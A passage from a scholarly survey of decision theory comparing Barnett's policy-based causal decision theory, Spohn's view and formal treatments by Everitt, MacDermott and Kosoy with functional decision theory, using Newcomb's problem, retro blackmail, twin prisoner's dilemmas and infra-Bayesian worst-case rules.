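In the 2018 thesis, Barnett puts a policy in the place of Spohn's decision situation and calls the result policy-based causal decision theory. Barnett believes the two theories are probably equivalent but considers the newer one easier to use. The values of Spohn's decision node are entire decision models. The values of Barnett's policy node are propositions such as "I am the kind of agent that takes one box in this problem", and each of them guarantees the corresponding act. The agent scores an act a as follows:

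EU(a) = Σ Cr(o | do(POLICY = π)) × U(o)

Here π is the policy of doing a in the present problem, o ranges over the possible outcomes, and Cr is the agent's credence. The agent performs the act with the highest score. So the agent intervenes on a policy but still ranks the acts available to it.

For Newcomb's problem, Barnett uses the same graph for CDT and for the new theory. It is the graph with a policy node given at the start, plus a variable for whether the predictor is accurate. The theories differ only in which node the agent sets:

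| Node the agent sets | Chance the box is full if it one-boxes | Chance the box is full if it two-boxes | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act (CDT) | p | p | Two-boxing, by $1,000 |
| Policy (Barnett) | 0.99 | 0.01 | One-boxing, by $979,000 |

An agent following Barnett's theory asks what would follow if it had been running a different procedure. That supposition is false but possible, so the calculation never involves supposing a contradiction, as FDT's can.

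Barnett's agents intervene on the policy instead of conditioning on it, so they also differ from agents following updateless EDT. The difference matters in the smoking lesion problem. Suppose that half the population has the lesion, including 90% of people disposed to smoke and 10% of everyone else. The probability of cancer is then 0.892 given a disposition to smoke and 0.108 given a disposition to abstain. With the stakes used earlier, smoking is worth −$891,000 and abstaining −$108,000, so conditioning favours abstaining. Intervening on the policy doesn't change the probability of the lesion, so the chance of cancer is 50% either way and smoking is worth $1,000 more.

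A policy can affect other people only if they can detect it. Barnett discusses a story of Parfit's in which an armed robber threatens to shoot a man's children one by one unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so threats no longer work on him. Barnett's theory recommends taking the drug, even to an agent whose policy was already to refuse to open the safe and not to report the robber's number plate. The robber is not a predictor and can find out what the man will do only by seeing him take the drug.

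Barnett adds the rule that an agent evaluating a policy should not condition on anything it observed between the start of the policy and the act. If the agent saw a coin land tails in that interval, it still gives heads its original probability, so it pays in counterfactual mugging. The later discussion of whether to update covers Barnett's defence of ignoring such observations. How much evidence the rule excludes depends on when the policy began.

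### When does a policy begin?

Barnett answers that the policy node stands for the earliest physical thing that represents and faithfully implements the agent's decision procedure. For an AI system, this is the original source code, whether in a computer file or written in pseudocode on a napkin, as long as it led causally to the running system. For a human, it is some collection of neurons.

The requirement that whatever the policy node represents must implement the procedure addresses a problem raised by Hilary Greaves, the philosopher who supervised the thesis. If the universe is deterministic, its initial state already settles what every agent will do. Without the requirement, the policy node could represent that initial state, and an agent choosing a policy would be treating the initial state as something it could choose. Barnett replies that the early universe determined the procedure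 but neither represented nor implemented it. Similarly, an AI agent may treat its original code as up to it, but not the programmer who wrote the code.

This definition also settles when a copy's life begins, a question Meacham left open. A program and its copy descend from the same original code, so they share a policy node and should both cooperate in the twin prisoner's dilemma.

Twins that are not copies are a harder case, and Barnett describes two ways they could arise. In one, a professor writes a complete decision algorithm on a whiteboard and two graduate students each build an agent that runs it. In the other, the professor writes only "Design an agent employing your favourite decision theory", and the students happen to build agents with the same algorithm without communicating. Barnett assumes that the students never make mistakes.

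In the first scenario, the policy node is the writing on the whiteboard, which causes both agents' acts. A policy of cooperating therefore gives each agent $1,000,000, and a policy of defecting gives each $1,000. In the second scenario, the professor's instruction does not specify an algorithm, so each agent's policy begins with its own student's design. Neither design influences the other, and defecting is worth $1,000 more whatever the other agent does, so both agents defect and each get $1,000. An FDT agent cooperates in both scenarios.

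Barnett presents this as a virtue because anyone using the theory has to say where a resemblance came from. The theory does explain why an accidental resemblance shouldn't count. But the agents in the second scenario know that they reason identically, just as those in the first do. Each loses $999,000 because of a fact about their ancestry that doesn't affect how reliably their acts match.

The definition is also stricter about errors before the policy than about errors after it. One-boxing still wins easily if a predictor misreads the policy 1% of the time. But if the students miscopy the whiteboard 1% of the time, the writing no longer completely determines what the agents do, and it isn't clear what follows. If the policy node then has to move forward to each student's code, a tiny chance of error turns cooperation into defection.

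Barnett is more troubled by the smoking lesion, as a footnote in the thesis shows. The lesion influences whether people smoke, so one might count it as part of their policy. Being the kind of person who smokes would then include having the lesion, and would be worth $1,000 − $990,000 = −$989,000, compared with −$10,000 for being the kind of person who abstains. The theory would then recommend abstaining, as EDT does. Barnett finds it intuitive that the lesion only influences the policy rather than being part of it, but concedes that where to draw the line in general looks "worryingly arbitrary".

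The wording of Newcomb's problem that Barnett quotes makes this worse, because it allows the predictor to rely on a gene that predetermines the agent's choice. If the gene is not part of the policy, intervening on the policy changes neither the gene nor the prediction, and the agent should take both boxes. If the gene is part of the policy, Barnett needs a reason to exclude the lesion. Barnett could say that the gene fixes the choice while the lesion only makes smoking more tempting, but that reason would also exclude a gene that made one-boxing 99% likely, which the predictor could use almost as well.

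An early starting point also limits the evidence an agent can use. Barnett criticises Meacham for having agents reason from ur-priors. Following the philosopher Preston Greene, Barnett argues that Newcomb's problem calls for causal reasoning from an earlier time but not for throwing away evidence, and says the new theory uses the agent's current credences. But if a policy begins with an agent's first code or the formation of its neurons, almost everything the agent has observed came after the policy. Under the rule about evidence, the agent cannot condition on any of it, so its credences are not very different from those in Meacham's theory.

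### Retro blackmail

The dispute over where to put the policy node began with retro blackmail. In this problem, a researcher works from the agent's original source code, and the agent can modify itself to refuse payment only after the researcher has obtained that code. In Barnett's version, a virus would cost $150 and the researcher demands $100.

A CDT agent declines the modification, and Soares and Fallenstein argue that an updateless variant of CDT would also pay. The researcher works out what a second "instance" of the agent, starting from the original code, would do. By causal reasoning, nothing the agent does from its inception onwards affects that instance.

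Barnett rejects this argument because it puts the policy in the wrong place. The original source code is the policy, so the researcher's copy is one of its effects. The graph matches the one for Newcomb's problem, with the copy replacing the prediction and the researcher's decision replacing the opaque box. If the policy is to pay, the researcher releases the virus and the agent loses $100. If the policy is to refuse, the researcher leaves the agent alone and it loses nothing. An agent following Barnett's theory therefore refuses and has no reason to avoid the modification.

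This works even if the researcher is sometimes wrong. Suppose they have probability r of correctly reading from the code whether the agent would pay, and they release the virus whenever they conclude that it would. A policy of paying then costs $100 × r on average, and a policy of refusing costs $150 × (1 − r), so refusing is better if r is greater than 60%.

Barnett calls the picture of an agent with no causal influence over its original code incoherent, since the code is supposed to reflect what the agent decides. That is too strong, because a running program is an effect of its code, and it is coherent to say that effects do not influence their causes. Barnett needs to claim instead that the code already counts as part of the agent, so that choosing a policy includes choosing the code. This places the agent's start slightly earlier than Soares and Fallenstein do, who place it at the agent's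 inception.

The reply also requires, as Barnett states, that the original code already specify an agent that follows the policy-based theory. Suppose the agent began as a CDT agent and adopted Barnett's theory only after the researcher took the code. Then the earliest thing that implements its present procedure is the rewritten code, which had no influence on the researcher's copy, so the agent should pay. Soares and Fallenstein were mainly asking whether an AI system that starts out with CDT would repair itself, and their pessimism about that is justified.

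Even an agent built to follow Barnett's theory is vulnerable to a blackmailer who predicts its behavior before it is designed. A researcher who never sees the code could know the programmer well enough to foresee what sort of agent they will write, and could commit to a decision about the virus before the programmer starts. The policy is not a cause of this forecast, so the agent has to treat the probability of blackmail as fixed, and paying again costs less than refusing. Barnett's definition moves the cut-off back from the agent's inception to its first design. An FDT agent has no such cut-off and would refuse, provided the researcher's forecast depends on what the agent's procedure outputs.

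### The gym membership

Judging an act by the policy behind it can give bad advice to an agent that has not followed the policy in the past. Barnett illustrates this with a case based on a suggestion by Greaves. A gym membership costs $600 and is worth $550 to the agent. Last year the gym offered a $100 discount to anyone who preregistered. The agent can't remember whether she did, and gives it probability p. If she preregistered, signing up now gains her $50, and if she did not, it loses her $50. The expected value of signing is therefore:

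p × $50 − (1 − p) × $50 = $100p − $50

A CDT agent signs if p is at least one half, which seems right. But the best overall plan was to preregister and then sign, for a gain of $50. If an agent must always do her part in the best plan, she should sign whatever p is, even if p is 10% and signing has an expected loss of $40.

Barnett avoids this result by using coarse policies, which differ only if they prescribe different acts in the decision the agent now faces. This leaves only two policies, signing and refusing, and neither specifies what she did last year. In Barnett's graph, nothing connects the policy to the preregistration, so its probability stays at p and the theory agrees with CDT.

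A critic could call this repair ad hoc, since "preregister and sign" looks like a perfectly good policy. Barnett answers that the coarse policies follow from the description of the case. If the agent is uncertain whether she preregistered, that act was independent of the policy she now controls, because otherwise she could tell from her policy what she had done.

This answer fails as a general principle. An agent in Newcomb's problem is just as uncertain whether the box is full, yet Barnett does not conclude that its contents are independent of her policy. She can be uncertain about an earlier event and still have influenced it. The relevant fact is whether the disposition she is now acting on also helped to produce that event, which depends on her history, not on what she remembers.

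If she acquired her present way of making decisions only last month, or never read last year's form, her policy had no influence on whether she preregistered, and the coarse treatment is correct. Now suppose that she has been the same sort of planner for years, and that 70% of people with a policy of signing in such cases also remember to preregister. Her credence that she preregistered, based on vague memories, is 40%. By that credence, signing loses $10 on average. If her policy influenced last year's act, and she evaluates the policy as Barnett's theory evaluates one-boxing, signing gains $20 on average. The second calculation is hard to believe, but it has the same structure as the argument for taking one box. Barnett avoids having to choose between the two calculations by leaving out the arrow from policy to preregistration.

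Coarse policies also fit badly with the rule against using later observations. Suppose that p is 80%, and that the agent then checks the gym's records and learns that she did not preregister. If she may not condition on this, signing still scores $30, so she signs even though she is certain to lose $50. The obvious remedy is a policy of signing only if the records show a preregistration, which scores 0.8 × $50 = $40, but this isn't one of the two coarse policies, which Barnett proposes only provisionally. A complete version of the theory would need policies that distinguish between possible observations but leave out past acts, and a causal reason for leaving those acts out.

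### Is it still causal decision theory?

All the effects of the policy node in Barnett's graph follow by ordinary causation, and defenders of CDT can accept every arrow, but they dispute what the agent is choosing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lewis's version of CDT concerns how things depend causally on the agent's *present* acts, and the principle of maximising utility applies only to options under the agent's direct control, which the agent could adopt immediately and at will. A policy that had to be in place last year is not such an option.

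The encyclopedia describes how causalists can acknowledge the advantages of being a one-boxer. They can say that someone who expects to meet the predictor should become disposed to take one box, even though doing so will be irrational when the time comes. An agent who failed to prepare has made a mistake, but CDT evaluates her act given her circumstances, including the results of past mistakes. James Joyce defends this position and thinks a two-boxer can wish she had the one-boxer's options without treating them as available to her.

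Barnett replies that the options are available. A policy is a list of pairs of a problem and an act, so anyone who is free to choose the act is free to choose among the lists that contain it. This is true of a policy understood as a list, but a predictor examines code or neurons, which existed before the agent made her choice. By taking one box, she makes it true that her list contains "one box" and gains evidence about what her neurons were like when the predictor examined them, but she doesn't change what they were like. Barnett argues that she controls the list, and then treats the effects of her neurons as if they were effects of the list. Elsewhere in the thesis, Barnett describes the link between the agent's action and the prediction as a non-causal dependency that matters to the decision.

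A reasonable defence of Barnett's method is that ordinary CDT idealises too. A two-boxer's act also has causes in her brain, which do(act) ignores. Joyce regards interventions as suppositions, not descriptions of what people physically do, so one could ask why supposing a different policy is less legitimate. Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour, whose view Schwarz summarises, thought that EDT and CDT disagree about whether acts count as interventions, not really about rational choice. On this view, Barnett has simply chosen a different variable to intervene on. But while an agent can believe that her choice will bring about the act, she can't believe that it will bring about a policy she already had, so supposing a different policy needs a justification that CDT does not provide.

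Spohn argues that his theory belongs to CDT because he rejects evidential reasoning in general. He allows an act to count as evidence only when the agent's own decision situation caused both the act and the thing it is evidence for. He also defines CDT by two principles, that a model of a decision should assign no probabilities to the acts under consideration and that it should include no causes of those acts. In a later talk, *Foundations of Decision Theory and Free Will*, he says these principles imply that an act can be evidence only for its own effects. His reduced graph for Newcomb's problem obeys the two principles, but it meets this implied condition only if a shadow arrow counts as causation, because the act is evidence for a prediction it did not cause. Spohn denies that the arrow represents any influence of the act on the prediction.

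The talk also casts doubt on Spohn's third smoking story, because he says there that people can influence their desires over time but do not choose them as they would a meal from a menu. A smoker whose desire is already causing cancer may therefore be unable to remove it, and refusing a cigarette would only deprive her of the pleasure. If the million in Newcomb's problem likewise depends on a decision situation that the agent was in before the predictor's visit, she needs a reason to treat that earlier state as something she is now deciding. FDT provides one by identifying her choice with the output of a procedure that the predictor also modelled. Soares and Fallenstein credit Spohn with discovering this idea independently, but his decision situation is a mental state, and all the arrows in his reflexive graph are causal.

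## Formal comparisons with functional decision theory, 2015 to 2025

Spohn and Barnett each argued for one-boxing by drawing a graph for a particular problem and choosing a node to intervene on. From 2015, AI researchers described the theories in general mathematical terms, so they could prove where the theories agree instead of checking one case at a time. A CDT agent gains nothing by considering whole policies in a treatment from 2015, but doing so makes it one-box in a treatment from 2023. These results seem to conflict, but both are correct because the two treatments place the intervention on different nodes.

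### Agents that act more than once

*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) extended the two standard theories from single choices to sequences of choices. AI researchers usually model an agent as separate from its environment, so that the environment has no information about the agent beyond the agent's actions. That suits a chess program, but a program that runs on a computer within its environment may meet copies of itself, or people who have read its source code. Everitt and colleagues therefore gave the environment a hidden state that can influence both what the agent perceives and what it does. In Newcomb's problem, the hidden state includes the contents of the opaque box.

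For a single act a followed by a percept e (whatever the agent perceives next), the theories differ only in the probability they give the hidden state s:

EDT: P(e | a) = Σₛ P(s | a) × P(e | s, a)

CDT: P(e | do(a)) = Σₛ P(s) × P(e | s, a)

In the sequential version, the agent acts, receives a percept that has some utility, and repeats this for a fixed number of steps. Its policy maps the history so far to the next act. EDT now has two versions, which differ in how much of its own future behaviour the agent treats as evidence. An "action-evidential" agent conditions only on its next act, while a "policy-evidential" agent conditions on the rest of its policy, including what it would do in situations that may never arise.

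The policy-evidential and action-evidential versions can disagree. Suppose a parasite makes people ill and also makes them fond of cats. The agent can pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it, and may later come across a kitten. Both kinds of agent would refuse to pet the kitten, since petting it is evidence of infection. The policy-evidential agent treats its policy of refusing as evidence of health from the start, so it concludes that it is probably healthy and doesn't see the doctor. The action-evidential agent treats refusing as evidence of health only if it actually meets a kitten, so it pays for the test.

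Everitt and colleagues argue that a policy-evidential agent usually can't make rain unlikely by planning to do something wildly out of character if it rains. The theory admits only policies that the agent would stick to, and once it was raining, the agent would usually prefer to do something else.

CDT does not split in this way. Everitt and colleagues considered a policy-causal version, in which the agent intervenes on all its remaining acts at once, and found that it assigns the next percept the same probability as intervening on the next act alone. To see why, write h for the history so far and aₜ for the act that policy π prescribes now:

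P(eₜ | h, do(π)) = Σₛ P(s | h) × P(eₜ | s, h, aₜ) × [the sum, over all later percepts, of the product of their probabilities]

The probabilities of the last percept, given everything before it, sum to 1, so that percept drops out. The earlier percepts then drop out in the same way, one at a time, back to the present. The bracket therefore equals 1, which leaves the formula for a single act. An intervention deletes the probability that an agent in hidden state s would perform the planned acts, but the evidential calculation keeps it in each term. This probability varies with s, so it doesn't cancel, which is why not petting the kitten is evidence about the parasite.

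The proof depends on how do(π) is defined. Everitt and colleagues define it as a set of interventions on the act nodes, one for each remaining step, and the hidden state lies upstream of them all. Their model has no policy node. This is the behaviour reading, on which an existing forecast can't change. If the graph had a policy node with an arrow to the hidden state, the first factor would become P(s | h, do(π)), which can differ between policies, and the argument would fail. So the result doesn't count against updateless CDT on the disposition reading. It confirms that a causal agent gains nothing by considering policies if a policy is merely a list of acts, at least when the agent's life has a fixed end. The model doesn't cover Satan's Apple, which has infinitely many pieces.

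These agents condition on the history at every step, so judging policies doesn't make them updateless either. In one variation of Newcomb's problem, the agent may look into the opaque box before choosing. Both kinds of evidential agent avoid looking, because they know they would take both boxes after seeing the contents. The causal agent is indifferent, since it will take both boxes anyway.

In another variation, the agent can pay $300,000 for a contract that fines it $2,000 if it takes both boxes. An evidential agent has no use for the contract. A causal agent signs if the predictor has not yet made its forecast, because the fine makes one-boxing the better act whatever the box contains, and the predictor will foresee this. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, signing raises the causal agent's expected winnings from $11,000 to $690,000. Signing after the forecast only loses money.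 On the disposition reading, an updateless causal agent whose disposition predates the forecast would expect to win $990,000 without buying the contract.

### Giving every variable a mechanism

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, supplied the missing node. In a mechanised causal graph, every ordinary variable has a second variable, its mechanism, which determines how it responds to its causes. The mechanism of the agent's act is its decision rule. When the agent makes only one decision, this is the same thing as its policy. For Newcomb's problem, the graph looks like this:

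```
policy ---> predictor's rule ---> prediction ---> payoff
policy ---> act --------------------------------> payoff
```

The graph closely resembles Barnett's, but Barnett added a policy node to explain a correlation in particular problems, whereas here every variable automatically gets a mechanism. An arrow from the agent's mechanism to the predictor's represents the predictor's accuracy.

MacDermott and colleagues describe FDT as CDT with two changes. The agent chooses a decision rule instead of an act, and it reasons with logical instead of physical causation. Making only the first change gives updateless CDT:

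CDT: E[U | do(act = a), observations]

Updateless CDT: E[U | do(policy = π)], in a graph of physical causes

FDT: E[U | do(policy = π)], in a graph of logical causes

E[U | …] is the expected utility given whatever follows the bar. In Newcomb's problem, an intervention on the policy affects the payoff through both the act and the prediction. An updateless CDT agent therefore takes one box, as Barnett's agent does.

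In the transparent version, the graph has an extra arrow from the prediction to the act, because the agent sees what the predictor did. The updateless formula has no term for this observation, so the agent's rule still affects the payoff through both the prediction and the act. The best rule is to leave the $1,000 when both boxes are full, as it is on the disposition reading of Meacham's theory. If the agent conditioned on the full box, the rule could no longer affect the payoff through the prediction, and taking both boxes would pay $1,000 more.

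The "first change" therefore combines two changes. The agent selects rules instead of acts, and it stops conditioning on what it has seen. MacDermott and colleagues say that both are necessary for an agent to act as it would have precommitted to act. They prefer the word "updatelessness" to "policy selection" because selecting a policy while conditioning on observations wouldn't have this effect. They add that it is hard to construct a reasonable problem in which an agent that conditions on its observations would act differently if it selected rules instead of acts.

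Updateless CDT differs from CDT in intervening on the agent's rule instead of the act, and in not conditioning on observations. Only the first difference matters in the ordinary Newcomb problem, because the agent observes nothing relevant before choosing. CDT recommends taking both boxes there, and updateless CDT recommends taking one. A causal agent that selected rules but still updated would take one box in that problem and both when the boxes were transparent. The taxonomy has no place for this agent, because it treats the two differences as a single choice between "updateful" and "updateless".

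### Where the twin's policy comes from

The twin prisoner's dilemma separates updateless CDT from FDT. In the version that MacDermott and colleagues use, two agents have identical source code, which compiles into a policy for each of them. On the physical interpretation, intervening on an agent's policy means changing the result of compiling its own code. The twin's policy comes from the same code, but the intervention doesn't touch the code:

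```
source code ---> agent's policy ---> agent's act ---> payoff
source code ---> twin's policy ----> twin's act ----> payoff
```

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an updateless CDT agent defects because defecting gains it $1,000 whatever the twin does. On the logical interpretation, an intervention changes how the agent's code compiles everywhere, including in the twin. The twin's policy then depends on the agent's, so an FDT agent cooperates.

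An agent using Barnett's version of updateless CDT would cooperate in this case, because its policy node is the shared source code. In both versions, the agent chooses a policy by its physical effects. The versions differ on whether the policy is the code or what the code compiles into, and the definition of a mechanised graph doesn't determine which is right.

The same ambiguity affects Newcomb's problem. MacDermott and colleagues say that updateless CDT and FDT agree there because the physical and logical graphs are the same. That holds if the predictor examined the compiled policy. But the predictor might have read the source code, as the blackmailer does in retro blackmail. In that case, if an intervention on the policy changes only the result of compiling the code, it doesn't affect the prediction, just as it didn't affect the twin's policy, and an updateless CDT agent should take both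 boxes. To get both one-boxing and defection against the twin, as in their taxonomy, the modeller has to assume that the predictor learns about the agent by a different route from the one that makes the twins alike.

### Six theories

The taxonomy has two dimensions. A theory may be evidential, causal or functional, and it may be updateful or updateless. Each of the six combinations has its own verdicts:

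| Theory | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

Updateless CDT is the only theory in the table that takes one box in both of Newcomb's problems and defects against a twin. MacDermott and colleagues cite Meacham among those who proposed intervening on the policy, so they evidently adopt the disposition reading of the causal version of his theory. Their taxonomy simplifies an informal one by Scott Garrabrant, which had a third dimension for whether agents think of themselves as physical objects or as algorithms. They treat this distinction as part of the difference between causal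 and functional theories. The distinction seems to make no difference for an evidentialist, because evidence about what this agent does is also evidence about what similar agents do.

They also compare how an agent could get the information each formula requires. An EDT agent can watch similar agents and record what they chose and how they fared. A CDT agent would need an experiment that assigned acts to agents at random, in a way no predictor could foresee. For updateless CDT, the experiment would randomly assign decision rules instead. No comparable experiment exists for FDT, because nobody has said how to observe the effects of changing a mathematical function wherever it appears. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* proposes a version of FDT designed to avoid such problems of definition rather than solve them.

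This is an advantage for updateless CDT, and the experiment also makes concrete the question of whether the policy causes the prediction. If the experimenters assign the rules before the predictor visits, agents with a one-boxing rule will find more full boxes than the others, but rules assigned afterwards will have no effect on the boxes. The experiment therefore measures the effect of a policy from a particular date, which someone has to choose. For an agent that has had its policy since before the visit, the earlier assignment seems the better model, but a causalist will answer that the agent is choosing now.

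Updateless EDT needs no experiment and recommends the same choices as FDT in all three problems. MacDermott and colleagues consider it probably an adequate substitute for FDT, since the two seem to disagree only in cases such as the smoking lesion, which philosophers suspect are badly defined. Someone who accepts this has less reason to want a causal theory. The remaining attraction of updateless CDT is that it ignores correlations that the policy doesn't cause, which is what the smoking lesion was invented to test.

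### Predictions that an agent can falsify

Mechanisms also solve a problem with transparent boxes. Suppose the predictor fills the second box if and only if it forecasts that the agent will take just that box. An agent might follow the rule of taking only that box if it is empty and both boxes if it is full. This makes the predictor wrong whatever it forecasts, so nobody can stipulate that it is accurate. In a graph without mechanisms, the act and the prediction would have to influence each other, creating a loop that causal graphs don't allow.

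Meacham dealt with this by excluding agents that follow such policies. MacDermott and colleagues instead propose that accurate predictions should always depend on the agent's rule and never directly on its act. For example, the predictor can forecast what the agent would do on seeing a full box, which is a fact about the agent's rule and involves no loop. The problem arises even without causal reasoning, because the statistical claim that 99% of one-boxers find a full box is false if every agent follows the contrary rule.

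A causal graph of an accurate predictor that shows the agent its forecast therefore needs something like a policy node, whichever decision theory the modeller favours. A CDT agent can use the same graph and still intervene on the act.

### Kosoy's definition of a causal problem

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, presented another comparison at a conference on agent foundations in 2025. She describes FDT and CDT without a graph, as different ways of choosing among policies. A problem has a set of possible outcomes, each a full account of what happens. Each outcome ω has a loss L(ω), where lower is better. An outcome is consistent with a policy π if the agent does nothing in it that π forbids.

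A decision problem for FDT assigns each policy π a probability distribution ν_π over the outcomes consistent with π. This distribution represents what would happen if the agent's procedure were π. The agent chooses the policy with the lowest expected loss, Σ ν_π(ω) × L(ω).

Kosoy calls a problem "formally causal" if any two policies π and π′ give the same probability to every outcome consistent with both:

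ν_π(ω) = ν_π′(ω) whenever ω is consistent with π and with π′

In a formally causal problem, a policy can make a difference only through the acts it leads to. Counterfactual mugging isn't formally causal. The agent does nothing on heads, so the outcome in which the coin lands heads and the agent receives the million is consistent with both paying and refusing on tails. But with an infallible predictor, that outcome has probability one half if the agent's policy is to pay and zero if it is to refuse. Newcomb's problem is trivially formally causal, because no outcome is consistent with both taking one box and taking two, so there are no probabilities to compare.

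CDT uses the same decision rule, but its distributions must be formally causal, and they represent what the agent's policy would cause. To turn an FDT problem into a CDT problem, the modeller has to supply two more things. One is ξ, the agent's beliefs about which policy it actually follows. The other is a causal interpretation κ, which gives the probability of each outcome if the agent's actual policy is π′ but it behaves according to π. The expected loss of π is then:

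Σ_π′ ξ(π′) × Σ_ω κ(ω | π′, π) × L(ω)

In the usual interpretation of Newcomb's problem, the forecast follows the actual policy π′ and the act follows π. Two-boxing is then worth $1,000 more than one-boxing for every value of π′, and therefore whatever the agent believes about itself.

Kosoy shows that CDT and FDT choose the same policies when a problem is formally causal and κ does not depend on the actual policy, so that κ(ω | π′, π) = ν_π(ω). The inner sum is then the same for every π′, and since the beliefs ξ add up to 1, the expression reduces to the FDT formula. EDT also chooses the same policies in a formally causal problem if the problem can be laid out as a tree of decisions.

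In the absent-minded driver problem, which has no predictor, CDT and FDT agree if CDT ranks only policies that the driver can follow. His route has two intersections that look identical, and at the second he cannot remember whether he has passed the first. Leaving the road at the first is worth 0, leaving at the second 4, and driving past both 1. Without the restriction, CDT would give the highest score to "continue at the first and leave at the second", which he cannot carry out.

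Formal causality doesn't determine whether a policy causes a prediction. In Newcomb's problem, Kosoy's definition allows the modeller either to choose the usual κ, which leads to two-boxing, or to let the forecast follow π, which leads to one-boxing. The second option matches the disposition reading when the forecast comes late enough. In counterfactual mugging, only the usual κ is allowed, because κ must itself be formally causal for each actual policy. Supposing that the agent would pay can't change the chance of a reward on heads, so a CDT agent in Kosoy's sense refuses to pay even if the predictor examined its policy yesterday.

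Kosoy's CDT therefore ranks whole policies by the prior but still holds the forecast fixed in the mugging, as on the behaviour reading. The updateless CDT of MacDermott and colleagues would pay in the mugging. In Kosoy's scheme, it would have to count as a form of FDT in which the modeller derives each ν_π from physical causes alone.

CDT and FDT can agree even without formal causality. XOR blackmail lacks it, because the chance of the outcome "no letter and no termites" depends on whether the agent would pay, even though the agent never acts in that outcome. On the natural causal interpretation, CDT still recommends refusing, as FDT does.

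### Coordinating with oneself

In two of Kosoy's examples, a CDT agent does badly even though no other player is responsible. In the self-coordination problem, a predictor tosses a coin and shows the agent the result. The agent then presses one of three buttons. Button C always pays $3. Buttons A and B each pay $4 if the predictor forecasts that the agent would have pressed the same button had the coin landed the other way. Otherwise they pay nothing.

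FDT recommends always pressing A or always pressing B, which earns $4. A CDT agent treats the forecast as settled by its actual policy, but it may be unsure what that policy is. If it thinks all nine policies are equally likely, it assigns a one-in-three chance that it would have pressed A on the other result. Pressing A is then worth $1.33 on average, so the agent presses C. It would prefer A to C only if it were more than 75% confident that it would have pressed A on the other result.

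Self-knowledge doesn't help, because an agent that is nearly certain it always presses C has every reason to keep doing so, and its belief is accurate. Always pressing A is just as stable for an agent that expects to press A, so whether a CDT agent gets $3 or $4 depends on the beliefs it starts with. The case resembles the choice between $10 and $20 that led Wei Dai to rank whole policies instead of single outputs. Kosoy's CDT agent already ranks whole policies, but it can still end up with $3 because it evaluates every policy against the same fixed forecast.

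In the self-prisoner's dilemma, the agent again sees the result of a coin toss and then cooperates or defects. Its opponent is itself, as the predictor forecasts it would have acted on the other result. With the payoffs used for the twins, the policies are worth:

| Policy | FDT's expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Always cooperate | $1,000,000 |
| Cooperate on one result, defect on the other | $500,500 |
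| Always defect | $1,000 |

A CDT agent always defects, whatever it believes about itself. On Kosoy's interpretation, the agent's actual policy determines the forecast and the supposed policy determines only how the agent plays, so defecting seems to gain $1,000 whichever forecast is made. The agent therefore receives $1,000 when it could have received $1,000,000.

On the disposition reading, with a forecast made late enough, an updateless causal agent gets $4 in the first problem and $1,000,000 in the second, because the same policy determines both its play and the forecast. The agent that MacDermott and colleagues describe would therefore cooperate with its counterpart in the other outcome of a coin toss, yet defect against a twin running the same code. A causalist can defend the difference, since the agent's policy influenced the forecast but not the twin. The pattern is still odd, because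 in both cases the agent can be sure that the other player reasons exactly as it does.

### Preparing for the worst forecast

Kosoy measures other theories against FDT but doesn't think FDT is well defined. Her own proposal, "disambiguative decision theory", belongs to infra-Bayesianism, an approach in which an agent works with a set of probability distributions and prepares for the worst of them. To score a policy π, the agent goes through every policy π′ that the predictor might have forecast, leaves out the outcomes in which it would have to violate π, and takes the largest remaining loss:

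Loss(π) = max over π′ of Σ ν_π′(ω) × L(ω), summing only over outcomes consistent with π

*Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* applies this method to XOR blackmail with a 1% chance of termites, $1,000,000 of damage and a demand for $1,000. Suppose the agent's policy is to pay. If the predictor forecast payment, the agent pays in 99% of cases and suffers the damage in the other 1%, for an expected loss of $10,990. If the predictor forecast refusal, the letter arrives only when there are termites, and paying would contradict the forecast, so that outcome is excluded and the expected loss is zero. The worst-case expected loss from paying is therefore $10,990. Refusing has an expected loss of $10,000 under either forecast, so the agent refuses. Under the same method, the agent pays in counterfactual mugging and takes one box in Newcomb's problem.

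An outcome that contradicts the forecast counts as zero loss, so a pessimistic agent ignores it and in effect plans for the forecasts that fit its policy. The calculation uses neither κ nor a policy node. Kosoy acknowledges the drawback that adding the same constant to every loss can change the recommendation, which isn't true of the other theories.

She proves that the rule agrees with FDT after enough repetitions if the problem is "stable". Roughly, a problem is stable if some policy that is best by FDT's standard stays best when one changes what it prescribes in situations that have no chance of arising. Both coordination problems are stable. Transparent Newcomb with an infallible predictor is not, if the predictor considers only what the agent would do on seeing a full box. Someone who would take both boxes never sees a full one, so in practice they behave like someone who would have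 left the $1,000, but only the person who would have left it gets the million. If the predictor sometimes fills the box by mistake, this difficulty disappears and the rule learns to leave the $1,000.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes a working infra-Bayesian agent for small problems of this kind. Such agents still need a hypothesis about how outcomes vary with the policy. They can learn from experience which hypothesis fits, but only if they started with the right one.

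### When a causal agent would not bother to commit

Kosoy doubts that FDT is well defined, so she also suggested a test that doesn't mention FDT. In this test, the agent has a chance to commit to a policy before anything else happens in a game. A theory is "precommitment-stable" in that game if not committing is among the choices it ranks highest. This is close to Meacham's question of whether a rule recommends itself.

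She first answered that CDT passes if the agent's decisions form a bottleneck, so that the outcome depends only on what lies downstream of them. She later called this treatment problematic because it still distinguished the policy the agent actually follows from the one it supposes. That distinction came from translating FDT problems into CDT problems and had no clear meaning without FDT.

In the revised version, a CDT problem is a causal graph in which some variables are decisions. The precommitment game adds an initial decision, where the agent can commit to any available policy or to none. If the agent commits, its later decisions never arise, and the acts its policy prescribes happen automatically. Kosoy calls the game "trivial" if the initial decision directly affects only those later decisions and the acts that replace them. In a trivial game, committing to a policy has the same consequences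 as following it freely, so the best commitment can't beat the best uncommitted policy. CDT is therefore precommitment-stable in every trivial game.

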